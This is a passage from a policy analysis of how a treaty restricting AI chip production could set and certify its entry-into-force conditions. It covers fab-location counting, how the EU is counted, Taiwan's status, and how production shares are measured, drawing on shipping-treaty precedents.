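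Governments argued in 1959 over whether to assign ships to the state where they were registered or the state of their owners. The IMO's founding treaty reserved at least eight of the 14 seats on its safety committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the other members elected neither, partly because foreigners owned most of their ships. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the right measure. One reason was that it was certain and easy to apply.

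A depositary would value the same qualities, but counting by headquarters could create a serious problem for a chip treaty. In 2018 Broadcom, a chip designer, moved its legal home from Singapore to the United States. If a manufacturer did the same, a large share of world production, and with it a veto, could be credited to another state without any machines moving. A location rule should therefore use the physical site of the fab, not the address of the subsidiary that owns it.

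### Counting the European Union once

The Netherlands, Germany and Ireland belong to the European Union, which also joins treaties in its own name in areas where its members have given it powers, such as trade. A treaty restricting exports of chips and equipment would probably need ratification by both the EU and its members. Without a counting rule, the depositary could count ASML's machines twice, once for the Netherlands and once for the EU.

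Treaties have a standard way to avoid double-counting ratifications. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, cites the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on persistent pollutants, under which an instrument from a "regional economic integration organization", usually the EU, does not count in addition to those of its members. Under the Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, an organisation with powers over everything in the treaty joins in place of its members, which stay out except on behalf of any territories outside its responsibility.

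A dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows why the rule needs care. The EU and each of its member states are WTO members. An amendment on access to medicines needed acceptance by 108 of the 162 members, and IP-Watch's *WTO Amendment on Access to Medicines Faces EU Conundrum* (2016) reported that nobody was sure how many had accepted it. Counting the EU as 29 members gave a total of 97, which was 11 short. Counting only the 28 states, which was the EU's method, gave 96. IP-Watch warned that this method could stop some amendments from ever taking effect, presumably those that every WTO member has to accept, because the total would always be one short.

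Under a footnote to the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022), one instrument of acceptance that the EU submits for itself and its member states counts as many times as there are EU member states in the WTO.

Production shares raise a further problem because the EU may ratify before some of its members do. This happened with the Paris Agreement, which needed ratification by states with 55 per cent of world emissions. India's ratification brought the total to 51.89 per cent, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 184*. The EU then deposited its instrument together with those of seven of its 28 members, including Germany and France, according to the European Commission's *EU triggers entry into force of global climate agreement* (2016). Only the emissions of those seven members counted, which was enough to reach 55 per cent.

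By contrast, the International Jute Study Group's 2001 terms of reference needed acceptance by participants with 60 per cent of world trade in jute. The European Community, the EU's predecessor in trade matters, could itself be one of those participants.

For EUV machines, this choice determines who has the veto. If an EU instrument brought in the production of every member, the EU could satisfy the lithography requirement before the Dutch parliament had voted. If only national instruments counted, the Netherlands would keep its veto. The national rule is safer, because Dutch authorities would have to let inspectors into ASML's factory. An illustrative clause could combine it with the location rule:

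> For the purposes of this Article, production counts towards the share of the State in whose territory it physically takes place. An instrument deposited by a regional economic integration organization adds neither a ratification nor any production to those of its member States.

### Why a UN depositary would refuse Taiwan

A location rule assigns TSMC's main fabs to Taiwan, but someone must then be able to ratify the treaty for Taiwan. In 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the representatives of the People's Republic of China as China's only legitimate representatives at the UN and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek. His government, the Republic of China, had kept China's seat after retreating to Taiwan in 1949. The Secretary-General follows the resolution when acting as depositary. According to the United Nations handbook, he will not accept instruments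 from the "Taiwan Province of China", the UN's name for the island.

Taiwan tried to join the UN's two main human-rights covenants in 2009, when its legislature approved them and President Ma Ying-jeou ratified them. The Republic of China had signed both in 1967, while it still held China's UN seat. The UN rejected the ratification documents in June 2009, citing Resolution 2758.

Opening a chip treaty to "all States" would not help Taiwan join. Successive Secretaries-General have said that they have no authority to decide whether a disputed territory is a state, and since 1973 they have followed the General Assembly's guidance. Some treaties use the more detailed "Vienna formula", which admits members of the UN or its specialised agencies, parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and any state that the General Assembly invites. Taiwan fits none of these categories. China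 is a permanent member of the Security Council, and the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) acknowledges that opposition from a permanent member has kept entities that otherwise appeared to be states out of the UN, which made it difficult for them to join treaties.

Drafters could choose a depositary other than the UN Secretary-General. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has three (the United States, Britain and Russia). Cold-war negotiators used this arrangement when they wanted every government to join but some governments did not recognise others. Taipei deposited its ratification of that treaty in Washington in 1970. A chip treaty that copied this arrangement could not use the UN as a depositary, because the Secretary-General refuses to share the role. China would also have to agree that a ratification Taipei deposited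 in Washington could count towards bringing the treaty into force, and it is unlikely to agree without some settlement on Taiwan's status.

### What Beijing, Taipei and Washington claim

Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the People's Republic is the only government entitled to represent China. In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the resolution settled who represents the whole country, including Taiwan. Critics often point out that the resolution does not mention Taiwan. The ministry replies that the vote was about who represented China, and that using the name "Republic of China" would have implied that this government still existed as a state. It also quotes UN legal opinions that describe Taiwan as a province "with no separate status".

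Global Times' *Lai authorities’ distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman based Beijing's claim to Taiwan on both the resolution and the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies said that Japan should return Taiwan to China. On 30 September 2026, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office repeated that the resolution had settled the matter politically, legally and procedurally, according to 赵 and 张's Xinhua report *民进党当局歪曲攻击联大2758号决议 国台办回应* (2026).

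Taipei's foreign ministry answers that the 150-word Resolution 2758 neither makes Taiwan part of China nor authorises Beijing to represent it in the UN system. It describes the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the People's Republic as separate, with neither subordinate to the other. The ministry says only Taiwan's elected government can represent the island's 23 million people (張, 2026, *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國*, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk).

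The United States takes a position between the two. It has had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1979, but supports what it calls Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in international bodies. In March 2026 Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, told a congressional hearing that the resolution dealt only with China's seat and did not determine Taiwan's sovereignty, according to The Tribune's *China accused of twisting UN resolution*.

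Jacques deLisle (2025), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports the narrower reading. He argues that the General Assembly did not decide whether Taiwan was a state and had no power to do so. The German Marshall Fund's *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 and Limits on Taiwan’s Access* adds that China's own premier, Zhou Enlai, expected the resolution to leave Taiwan's status undecided. The resolution's 1971 wording fits this reading better than Beijing's. But UN practice since then has followed Beijing on the point that matters to a depositary, and a chip treaty cannot wait for lawyers to settle the remaining legal questions.

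This makes Taiwan hard to name in an annex of required states. Beijing would reject "Taiwan" or "Republic of China" in a list of states. Taipei would reject "Taiwan, Province of China", which would also suggest that Beijing could ratify on Taiwan's behalf. The drafters could not solve this by omitting Taiwan, as the test-ban negotiators did with Yugoslavia.

### A criterion does not settle who ratifies

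A production criterion avoids naming Taiwan, but the calculation still has to account for Taiwan's wafers. Suppose a treaty needs ratification by "States" with two-thirds of world capacity for logic chips below 20 nm. Taiwan has about 45 per cent of that capacity, the United States 24 and China 11. If the clause does not mention Taiwan, officials could treat its share in three ways.

| Taiwan's capacity | Highest share that ratifying states can reach | States that block alone |
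|---|---|---|
| Counts as China's | 100% | China |
| Stays in the world total, with no one able to ratify for it | 55% | None needed, as the threshold is out of reach |
| Left out of the count | 100% of the remainder | United States |

Beijing would not have to make a special claim, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty normally binds a state throughout its territory, and Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. Counting Taiwan's fabs would raise China's share to 56 per cent, and China and the United States together could reach 80 per cent. The treaty would then take effect with Taiwan's fabs counted as covered, although Beijing could not send an inspector into any of them.

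The UN has before accepted a treaty signatory that did not control the territory it signed for. While South Africa controlled Namibia, the Convention on the Law of the Sea allowed a UN council to sign for the territory, and the council joined many other treaties too. Taiwan's case is otherwise very different. The council's inability to police Namibia's coast did little damage to the law of the sea, but a chip treaty would fail if the government that signed for the largest producer could not enforce the treaty there.

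If Taiwan's output stays in the world total and no one can ratify for it, the other producers together can reach only 55 per cent. Drafters could lower the threshold to 50 per cent, but they would then need almost every other producer to ratify, and the treaty would still enter into force without Taiwan. Tests that require ratification by "every State" with a third of production, or with a certain kind of fab, could instead be too easy to meet, because they would not require Taiwan's ratification if the depositary does not treat it as a state.

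Leaving Taiwan out of the count may be the worst choice, although it produces the most reassuring figures. The United States would have 44 per cent of the remaining capacity and China 20 per cent. The treaty would enter into force once states with two-thirds of the remaining capacity had joined, but those states would have only about 37 per cent of the world's actual capacity.

The clause therefore has to say whose acceptance counts for Taiwan's production. Existing practice offers several models.

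### A separate customs territory

The WTO comes closest to a full solution. Its membership is open to any state and to any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade. The phrase comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. The WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT* explains that a government accepted that agreement for its home territory and its other territories, but could exclude separate customs territories. Hong Kong used its trade autonomy to take part in its own right, first under British rule and then as part of China.

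Taiwan joined the WTO in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which the WTO shortens to Chinese Taipei. On 18 February 2025, Taiwan's representative deposited the 90th acceptance of the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Chinese Taipei formally accepts Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, bringing tally to 90* (2025). The agreement needed acceptance by two-thirds of WTO members and took effect in September 2025, so Taiwan's acceptance counted towards entry into force in the same way as any other member's.

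The WTO's *How to present the instrument of ratification?* describes the organization's depositary practice as closely following the UN's. The result for Taiwan differs because the WTO's membership clause does not require a member to be a state.

A chip treaty could copy this by replacing "States" with "States and separate customs territories" wherever it counts ratifications or production. The same wording would work for a coverage threshold, an individual-share test or a capability test. A named list could include Taiwan under its full WTO name, with the heading "States and separate customs territories".

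Beijing might still object. It accepted the formula for a trade body that it wanted to join, and a treaty with intrusive inspections and limits on AI looks more like a security agreement. Taipei has accepted the name before but might resent sharing a category with Hong Kong. The drafters could answer part of Beijing's objection by adding that participation does not affect any party's position on sovereignty.

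### A fishing entity

Fisheries agreements need to include Taiwan because its fleet is among the largest on the high seas. They use the term "fishing entity", which avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Under the convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific, adopted in 2000, a fishing entity can agree in writing to be bound by the same rules as the parties. It then takes part in the work of the convention's commission, including its decisions.

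A "chip-producing entity" would fit a capability test well, because having a fab would be enough to define one. But the Pacific convention lets a fishing entity make its commitment only after the convention has entered into force, so Taiwan's commitment could not help bring it into force. A chip treaty would instead have to open this route from the day of signature and count the entity's production once it had delivered its instrument.

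### Chinese Taipei as a statistical label

The OECD lists Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei" and refers to "economies" instead of countries. A treaty could do the same in an annex of production shares. The International Copper Study Group of 1989 is a precedent for such an annex. Its terms of reference required acceptance by states with 80 per cent of the copper trade, based on the shares annexed to them.

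The label keeps Taiwan's output separate from China's, which prevents Beijing from claiming it by default. But it gives nobody the power to ratify, so it has to be combined with one of the other models. Otherwise the annex will list the 45 per cent with no way to count it as covered.

### A parallel undertaking

Taiwan could also accept the treaty's rules in a separate agreement, without becoming a party. The United States already makes agreements with Taipei through the American Institute in Taiwan and its counterpart, the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which are not formally embassies. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* mentions a memorandum that the two offices signed on 15 January 2026, in which the Taiwanese side promised to help establish industrial parks in the United States.

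Taiwan has also accepted outside review of its compliance with treaties it could not join. After the UN refused its ratification of the human-rights covenants, Taiwan made the covenants part of domestic law and invited ten independent experts to Taipei in 2013 to review its first report, according to IPS (2013). That review was voluntary, but a chip treaty would need inspectors whom Taipei could not turn away.

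Nuclear inspections are a better precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency has continued to inspect its nuclear facilities since 1971 under arrangements that include an agreement with the United States. The agency describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental. Beijing has tolerated inspections on these terms for decades, which suggests it might tolerate them at a fab.

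With a named list, the drafters could leave Taiwan out of the annex and add a separate condition:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after all States listed in Annex 1 have deposited their instruments of ratification and the [Technical Body] has confirmed that binding inspection arrangements equivalent to those of this Treaty apply to the production sites listed in Annex 2.

Annex 2 would list fabs by address, so it would not have to describe Taiwan as a state, a territory or a province. A coverage threshold could do the same by adding production under such arrangements to the ratifying states' production. The individual-share and capability tests would need an extra sentence applying them to the sites.

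Taipei would have an effective veto under this clause even though it could not ratify the treaty. It would have good reason to bargain with that veto, because it would be accepting limits on its most important industry without a vote on the body that set them. An observer seat might not be enough. If Taipei gave its undertaking only to Washington, Beijing might see this as American control over Taiwan's chips, so it would be better for Taipei to give the undertaking to the treaty's own inspectorate.

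The parallel undertaking is probably the easiest of these models for Beijing to accept, but the separate customs territory gives Taiwan the stronger position. If negotiators choose the parallel undertaking, it should take effect on the same day as the treaty and end if the treaty ends. Otherwise, TSMC's fabs could be under limits that no longer apply to their competitors.

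## Measuring and certifying production shares

After a treaty assigns each factory to a state, each state's share of production still has to be calculated. A data firm or an agency collects figures from companies and governments, someone checks them, and the depositary announces whether the ratifying states have met the condition. A government that dislikes the result may then object.

The AI treaty drafts contain no procedure for measuring and certifying production shares. Shipping treaties have had to develop a similar procedure, because many of them take effect only when the ratifying states have a set share of the world's fleet. The Ballast Water Management Convention seemed to have passed its threshold when it had not. The Hong Kong ship-recycling convention had a condition that states could meet and later stop meeting.

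### The ballast water threshold

The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires ships to manage the seawater they take on for balance, so that they do not spread invasive species when they release it in other ports. The convention would take effect 12 months after at least 30 states had joined whose merchant fleets together made up at least 35 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.

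Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November 2015, which brought the total to 47 states and left only the tonnage in doubt. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets and checks technical standards for ships, reported that the 47 states had 34.07 per cent of the world fleet on IMO's data for 2014 (ABS, 2015). That was almost a percentage point below the required share, but fleets had changed since 2014.

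IMO gets its tonnage figures from a commercial firm, IHS Maritime & Trade, which normally supplies two sets a year (IMO, 2015). The 31 December figures are used for treaties. The 30 June figures help determine how much each member state pays towards IMO's budget, and states have until 31 October to confirm their own tonnage. The budget deadlines are tight, so IHS sometimes has to send the June figures before it can verify them.

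On 16 December 2015 IMO released the June tonnage data to its members. On those figures, the November ratifications might have taken the convention past 35 per cent. The margin was as small as 0.02 or 0.03 of a percentage point, according to industry sources in Seatrade Maritime News (2015). Some of the data were unverified, and several parties had gained or lost ships since June, so IMO's Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, announced nothing and asked IHS to verify the tonnage as it stood when the three states ratified.

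While IHS was still checking, IMO confirmed that the 47 states had at most 34.56 per cent, so the convention had not met its condition. The final figure, based on verified data for 31 December, was 34.35 per cent, according to ECO Magazine's *IMO*. That was about two-thirds of a point below the June figures, a difference more than 20 times the apparent margin. Some of the difference may reflect ships that changed registers after June rather than mistakes.

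If Sekimizu had accepted the June figures, the convention would have taken effect on 24 November 2016 without meeting its own condition. Shipowners would have had to start fitting treatment equipment, and any owner or government that resented the cost could have argued that the convention was not in force. But waiting created uncertainty too, because nobody knew how long the check would take, as ABS pointed out. It was also unclear whether, if the check confirmed the tonnage, the 12 months would run from Indonesia's ratification on 24 November 2015.

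Finland settled the matter by joining on 8 September 2016. IMO (2016) announced that the convention now had 52 parties with 35.1441 per cent of world tonnage and would enter into force a year later. That margin of about a seventh of a percentage point was also much smaller than the earlier error, but IMO presumably accepted it this time because it now had verified December data.

### The Hong Kong convention's moving ratio

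The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets standards for breaking up old ships safely. It needed the states that register ships as well as the states that dismantle them, so its drafters set three conditions:

- At least 15 states have joined.
- Their merchant fleets make up at least 40 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.
- Their combined maximum annual recycling volume over the preceding ten years is at least 3 per cent of the gross tonnage of their own fleets.

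The convention would take effect 24 months after states had met all three.

Two months after the convention was adopted, IMO's environment committee passed a resolution on calculating recycling volume, *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2009). It invites the Secretary-General to use the table of ships broken up in each country in *World Casualty Statistics*, published annually by the data firm Lloyd's Register-Fairplay. He takes each state's highest annual figure from the past ten years and adds these figures together. The resolution also recognises that he alone, as depositary, is responsible for determining when states have met the conditions.

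Using each state's highest year makes past output a rough measure of capacity. A state does not lose weight because its yards had a slow year, and it cannot shrink its share by slowing them down just before the count. Wafer starts per month also measure capacity, so they give a chip treaty the same protection. But under the highest-year method, a yard that closed eight years ago may still count, and the sum of different states' best years may be more than they have ever recycled together in a single year.

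IMO's September 2021 status report, *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions*, applies the formula. The convention then had 17 states, whose fleets came to 426,940,146 gross tonnes, or 29.77 per cent of the world fleet. Their recycling volume was 13,950,584 gross tonnes, or 3.27 per cent of their combined fleet tonnage. The ratifying states had therefore met the recycling condition but were more than ten percentage points short of the fleet-size condition.

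Persuading states with large fleets to join was the obvious way to close that gap, but each new fleet also increased the tonnage against which the convention measured recycling. The ratifying states had 13.95 million tonnes of recycling volume, so their combined fleet could grow to 465 million tonnes, about 32 per cent of the world fleet, before the ratio of recycling volume to fleet tonnage fell below 3 per cent. At the required 40 per cent of the world fleet, the ratio would have been 2.43 per cent. If more states with many ships and no breaking yards had ratified, the convention would therefore have stopped meeting the recycling condition, which it had already met.

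At least one more recycling state had to join. India, Bangladesh, China, Pakistan and Turkey together did an average of 98 per cent of the world's ship recycling between 2011 and 2020. India and Turkey had already joined, so the missing 3.3 million tonnes almost certainly had to come from Bangladesh, China or Pakistan. The convention named none of them, but it could hardly enter into force without at least one of those three.

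Bangladesh and Liberia deposited their instruments on the same day, 26 June 2023. Bangladesh brought recycling capacity, and Liberia brought one of the world's largest fleets. IMO (2023) gave the new totals:

| | Required | September 2021 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 15 | 17 | 22 |
| Share of world fleet | 40% | 29.77% | 45.81% |
| Recycling volume, gross tonnes | – | 13,950,584 | 23,848,453 |
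| Recycling volume as a share of their own fleets | 3% | 3.27% | 3.31% |

IMO's announcement gives the last figure as a percentage of the "required recycling volume". This must be a mistake, because the convention measures recycling against the ratifying states' fleets. If Liberia had joined without Bangladesh, the ratio would have been about 2 per cent, assuming little change in the other states' recycling volumes.

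The date of a ratification can matter too. Before Bangladesh joined, the shipping newspaper TradeWinds reported that a quirk in the counting restricted when the country could deposit its documents. Timing can matter partly because a state's recorded capacity falls when its best year drops out of the ten-year window, even if its yards are as busy as before.

The convention took effect on 26 June 2025. Later changes in the ratio did not affect that date, because the 24 months ran from when states first met the conditions. MarineLink reports that the convention now has 24 parties, including Pakistan and the Marshall Islands, with 57.15 per cent of world tonnage.

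A chip treaty could easily repeat this problem by accident. Suppose it required the ratifying states to make enough HBM for a set share of their own AI processors, so that no party depended on outsiders. South Korea's ratification would help to meet that condition, but Taiwan's could undo it by adding many more processors that need HBM. If the treaty instead measured the ratifying states' share of world production of each product, another ratification could never lower that share. The share could still fall if production grew faster elsewhere, unless the treaty fixed a reference date.

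### How good the chip data are

No public register records what each fab can make in the way that government registers record merchant ships' tonnage. The OECD's fab database is the closest to an official source, and most of its data come from two commercial suppliers, SEMI and TechInsights. The SEMI data are from *World Fab Watch* for the third quarter of 2025, and the TechInsights data are from two databases, one from September 2024 and one from 2023. OECD staff correct and supplement these data with company reports, interviews and press coverage. A total for September 2025 may therefore include details that are two years old.

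SEMI's *World Fab Forecast*, a related product, gives an idea of how the suppliers work. SEMI compiles it from public information, such as companies' spending plans and announcements of new fabs, and checks it with up to 50 inquiries a week and periodic company visits. At that rate, asking about each of 1,500 fabs once would take at least 30 weeks. These methods are reasonable for market research, but SEMI never meant them to be used to determine whether a treaty is in force.

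The suppliers disagree about basic facts, as the OECD found when it compared their records with the companies' own websites:

| | Company's list | SEMI | TechInsights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's foundry nodes below 20 nm | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14 | 3, 8, 9, 11 | 3, 5, 10, 14 |
| GlobalFoundries' newest node | 12 | 9 | – |

If a treaty drew the line at 10 nm, GlobalFoundries would have advanced capacity according to SEMI's data but none according to the company's own. SEMI also records only one node for each fab, usually the newest that the fab can make. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, with a fifth of them at 7 nm and the rest at 14 nm, could appear as a 7 nm fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. TechInsights lists several nodes for each fab with a rough share for each, which suits a treaty better if the shares are right.

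In its figures by chip type, the OECD counts a fab in every category of chip it can make, each time at full capacity. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and can make both analog chips and specialty memory therefore adds 40,000 to each total. This double counting affects only about two of the 48 fabs that make advanced logic, because 96 per cent of them make nothing else.

The OECD classifies 810 fabs but leaves another 375 out of these categories because it cannot tell what they make. Most of the 375 are probably small or old, since a company can hardly build an advanced logic fab unnoticed. Still, small omissions could matter. Taiwan and the United States can together make 2.39 million advanced logic wafers a month, about 68 per cent of a world capacity of roughly 3.5 million. If the count missed two average-sized fabs in other countries, their combined share would fall below a two-thirds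 threshold.

Chinese capacity is the most likely to be left out. The OECD says that some companies, including Chinese ones, have little reason to be open about their technology and output. Commercial databases have sometimes added Chinese fabs only after the press reported on them.

The OECD has no separate figure for HBM and does not yet cover lithography machines or packaging. For the other two indicators, a depositary would for now have to take HBM shares from market researchers and lithography figures from ASML's own accounts. ASML's sales figures are probably accurate, because investors depend on them, but the treaty would be relying on a company whose business it restricts.

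Under the contracts behind the database, suppliers provide data for individual fabs on condition that the OECD publishes only totals that do not reveal any one company's figures. A government that disputed its share therefore could not see the fab records behind it. The OECD also says that confidence intervals for the data would be meaningless, because many of the figures are the suppliers' estimates rather than measurements.

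### The capacity survey that lost its members

The industry used to have a better source of capacity data. From the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, published Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), a quarterly survey that pooled figures supplied by manufacturers.

In 2011 three Taiwanese companies stopped taking part in the survey: TSMC, its smaller rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya. The loss of the world's two largest foundries made most comparisons with earlier quarters invalid, according to Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011). The SIA said at the time that it was trying to bring TSMC back.

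EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (February 2012) reported that the SIA was ending its SICAS capacity survey because of changes in the survey's membership. By one analyst's estimate, SICAS had once covered 88 per cent of world capacity. It covered 70 per cent just before the Taiwanese companies left and 57 per cent afterwards. Almost three years later, Jewell (2014) wrote in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* that the industry had had no reliable global capacity data since.

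TSMC told EE Times that it regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process node, as trade secrets, though it continued to publish general information about how fully it was using its fabs. A coverage threshold for advanced logic requires those detailed figures, from TSMC more than from any other company.

UMC left the survey for a different reason. TSMC's departure would have made it the only Taiwanese foundry taking part, and its spokesman said the results would have reflected "a data pool of one". Combining companies' figures protects their secrets only if there are several companies, and advanced chipmaking has too few. TSMC owns almost all of Taiwan's advanced logic capacity, so publishing Taiwan's figure would nearly reveal TSMC's.

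Companies reported to SICAS voluntarily and could stop at any time. A treaty in force could oblige its parties to make their companies report. But production shares have to be calculated before the treaty can enter into force, so the calculation has to use data that governments and companies provide voluntarily or that is sold commercially.

### Who gains from a wrong figure

A government may want to overstate or understate its production share, depending on what it wants from the treaty. A state that has ratified and wants the treaty to take effect early has reason to overstate its production. So does a hold-out that wants to stop the treaty, since a large enough share would let it block the treaty alone. But a hold-out that wants its rivals bound while it stays free has reason to hide production, because the other states' shares then appear larger.

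Hiding production outside the treaty raises the ratifying states' share more than exaggerating production inside it by the same amount. Suppose the ratifying states make 64 units, one state outside makes 36, and the threshold is two-thirds. The ratifying states would have to invent eight units, claiming 72, to reach the threshold. The state outside could bring them to it by hiding four.

If the ratifying states produce R, the others produce H and the threshold is a share T of total production, the ratifying states meet it when R is at least H × T/(1 − T). At a two-thirds threshold the multiplier is two, so hiding one unit of a non-ratifying state's production has the same effect as inventing two units for a ratifying state. At 90 per cent the multiplier is nine. With a high threshold, the result therefore depends heavily on production figures for the states that have not joined, which are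 usually the hardest to check.

China has about 11 per cent of advanced logic capacity, which would give it a veto at a 90 per cent threshold. It would have no veto if the OECD's database had recorded about 50,000 fewer Chinese wafers a month, which is less than the capacity of one average advanced logic fab. A discrepancy of that size could be accidental or deliberate.

In such a case, Chinese officials may want to conceal 7 nm production from the American officials who enforce export controls, but they would need to prove it to keep a veto over the treaty. It is hard to say which concern would matter more to them. Companies seeking subsidies or customers may also exaggerate their newest processes, while those worried about competitors may disclose as little as possible.

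A government is probably more likely to misdescribe a real production line than to invent one, because fabs are large and their equipment comes from few suppliers. It could, for example, report 7 nm wafers as 14 nm. It could also hurry a test run before the reference date to gain a larger share, because the OECD counts a fab as in production from its first complete test run. The treaty should count only the capacity of machines that are installed and running on that date.

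IMO's June tonnages show another source of bias. They help determine what each member pays, so a state has some reason to prefer a low figure. IMO left them unchanged after the ballast water check and did not use them to decide whether the convention had met its condition for entry into force. A chip treaty that charged members according to production should likewise keep separate figures for its budget and its entry into force.

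### A certification procedure

An expert body should calculate the shares, and the depositary should announce the result. The Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft could not do the calculation, because it would not exist until the treaty was in force. Governments could instead set up a preparatory commission when they adopt the text, as they did for the test-ban treaty. The Vienna Convention supports this arrangement, because a treaty's clauses on entry into force and on the depositary's functions apply as soon as its text is adopted.

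An illustrative clause could read:

> The Preparatory Commission shall calculate the production shares for this Article from the sources in Annex 3, in the order listed, without rounding any figure. If the ratifying States' share is within [three] percentage points of the threshold, independent auditors shall examine the data before the Commission reports to the Depositary. Any State or separate customs territory may object to the report, with evidence, within [60] days, and the Commission shall decide on all objections within a further [60] days. The Depositary shall then announce whether the condition has been met. No later correction of the data shall affect an announcement that the condition has been met.

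Naming the data source in advance matters because the choice can decide the result, as it does with GlobalFoundries. Once governments know which database gives them a veto, they will find technical reasons to prefer it. The annex needs several sources because data publishers change. Lloyd's Register-Fairplay became IHS Maritime & Trade, which continued to compile the ship-recycling statistics, but SICAS ended with no successor. China might also object to SEMI, which has its headquarters in California, so the negotiators may have to agree on a second supplier and a rule for cases where the two suppliers' figures differ.

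A rule on rounding is easy to write, but drafters may forget to include one. In its interim finding on ballast water, IMO thought the figure could be as high as 34.56 per cent, which rounds up to 35. The final figure, 34.35 per cent, rounds down to 34. The commission could avoid percentages by comparing wafer capacity directly. A two-thirds threshold is met if three times the ratifying states' capacity is at least twice the world total.

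It is better to use a safety margin only to trigger an audit than to add it to the threshold. Raising the threshold would ensure that the treaty starts only when the ratifying states clearly hold the required share, but it would also lower the share that a state needs in order to block. With a margin of three points, the blocking share falls from 33.3 to 30.3 per cent at a two-thirds threshold, and from 10 to 7 per cent at a 90 per cent threshold. The latter change could give a veto to South Korea, which may have just under 10 per cent of advanced logic capacity.

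The width of the audit band has to be a political choice because the suppliers' estimates give no statistical basis for setting it. One percentage point would have been enough for ballast water, but three may be too few for chips. TrendForce's and the OECD's estimates of Taiwan's share differ by more than 20 points, though mostly because they count different things at different times. Even a three-point band would have required an audit in the case of Taiwan and the United States, which together have 68 per cent.

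The auditors would need to see figures for individual fabs under a duty of confidentiality and publish only whether the ratifying states had reached the threshold. TSMC might accept that more readily than a quarterly survey that its competitors could read. A fab's owner could still refuse, and nobody could compel it before the treaty is in force. The auditors could then estimate the fab's capacity from the number of lithography machines delivered to it, if the equipment makers agreed to help. The treaty should allow such estimates so that a company or government cannot stop the calculation by withholding data.

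Confidentiality makes objections harder to settle, because a government cannot easily challenge figures it is not allowed to see. One compromise is to show each government the records for fabs on its own territory and let the auditors answer questions about the rest. Taiwan should have the same rights even if it cannot ratify the treaty, since no one else is likely to know its capacity as well.

States that have not ratified should also be able to object, because they may have the best information about their own production. They may also want to delay the treaty, so the clause requires evidence and sets deadlines for both the objection and the decision. Without such a clause, the Vienna Convention only requires the depositary to bring a dispute about its work to the attention of the signatories and the states that have ratified. It sets no time limit for resolving the dispute.

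The drafters also have to decide when the waiting period begins, a question ABS raised about ballast water. If it runs from the last ratification, verification uses up part of the time fabs and inspectors have to prepare. If it runs from the depositary's announcement, everyone gets the full period, but a hostile government can object and delay entry into force by up to 120 days. The announcement is probably the better starting point for a treaty that needs inspectors ready on the first day, and the deadlines limit the delay.

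Better data should become available once the treaty is in force. Under an IMO proposal for the Hong Kong convention, parties would report the number and tonnage of ships they recycled each year, and the secretariat would publish an annual summary from 2026. Parties to a chip treaty could report their wafer production in the same way, and inspectors could check the reports.

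## Keeping the criterion current as the supply chain moves

Certified shares describe the industry on the reference date, which is the date or period whose production data determine whether states have met the condition. Ratification can then take years. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force seven years after its adoption, and the Ballast Water Management Convention took thirteen. Leadership in chipmaking can move from one country to another in less time.

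### How far production has moved

In 1980 the American company GCA had 90 per cent of the world market for steppers, the machines that print a chip's pattern on a wafer one small area at a time. Chuma and Aoshima (2003), in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, describe how quickly that lead disappeared. Nikon introduced its first stepper in 1980 and was the world's largest supplier by 1990. It grew along with its customers, Japanese companies such as Toshiba and NEC that dominated the DRAM market, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*. ASML had less than 10 per cent of the market in 1990 but took the lead in 2002, helped by its purchase of an American rival, SVGL.

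The table applies a two-thirds coverage threshold to each period and credits each company's machines to its home country.

| Period | Largest shares | Block alone at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | United States 90% | United States |
| 1995 | Japan 74%, Netherlands 14% | Japan |
| First half of 2002 | Japan 51%, Netherlands 45% | Japan, Netherlands |
| 2026, EUV machines only | Netherlands 100% | Netherlands |

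A treaty that fixed its data in 1995 would still give Japan a veto over lithography and would not require the Netherlands to join. How market share is measured also affects when a veto passes from one state to another. ASML shipped 22 per cent of machines in 2001, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?*, well below the 30 per cent that Chuma and Aoshima give for 2000. By 2011 it had 57 per cent of shipments.

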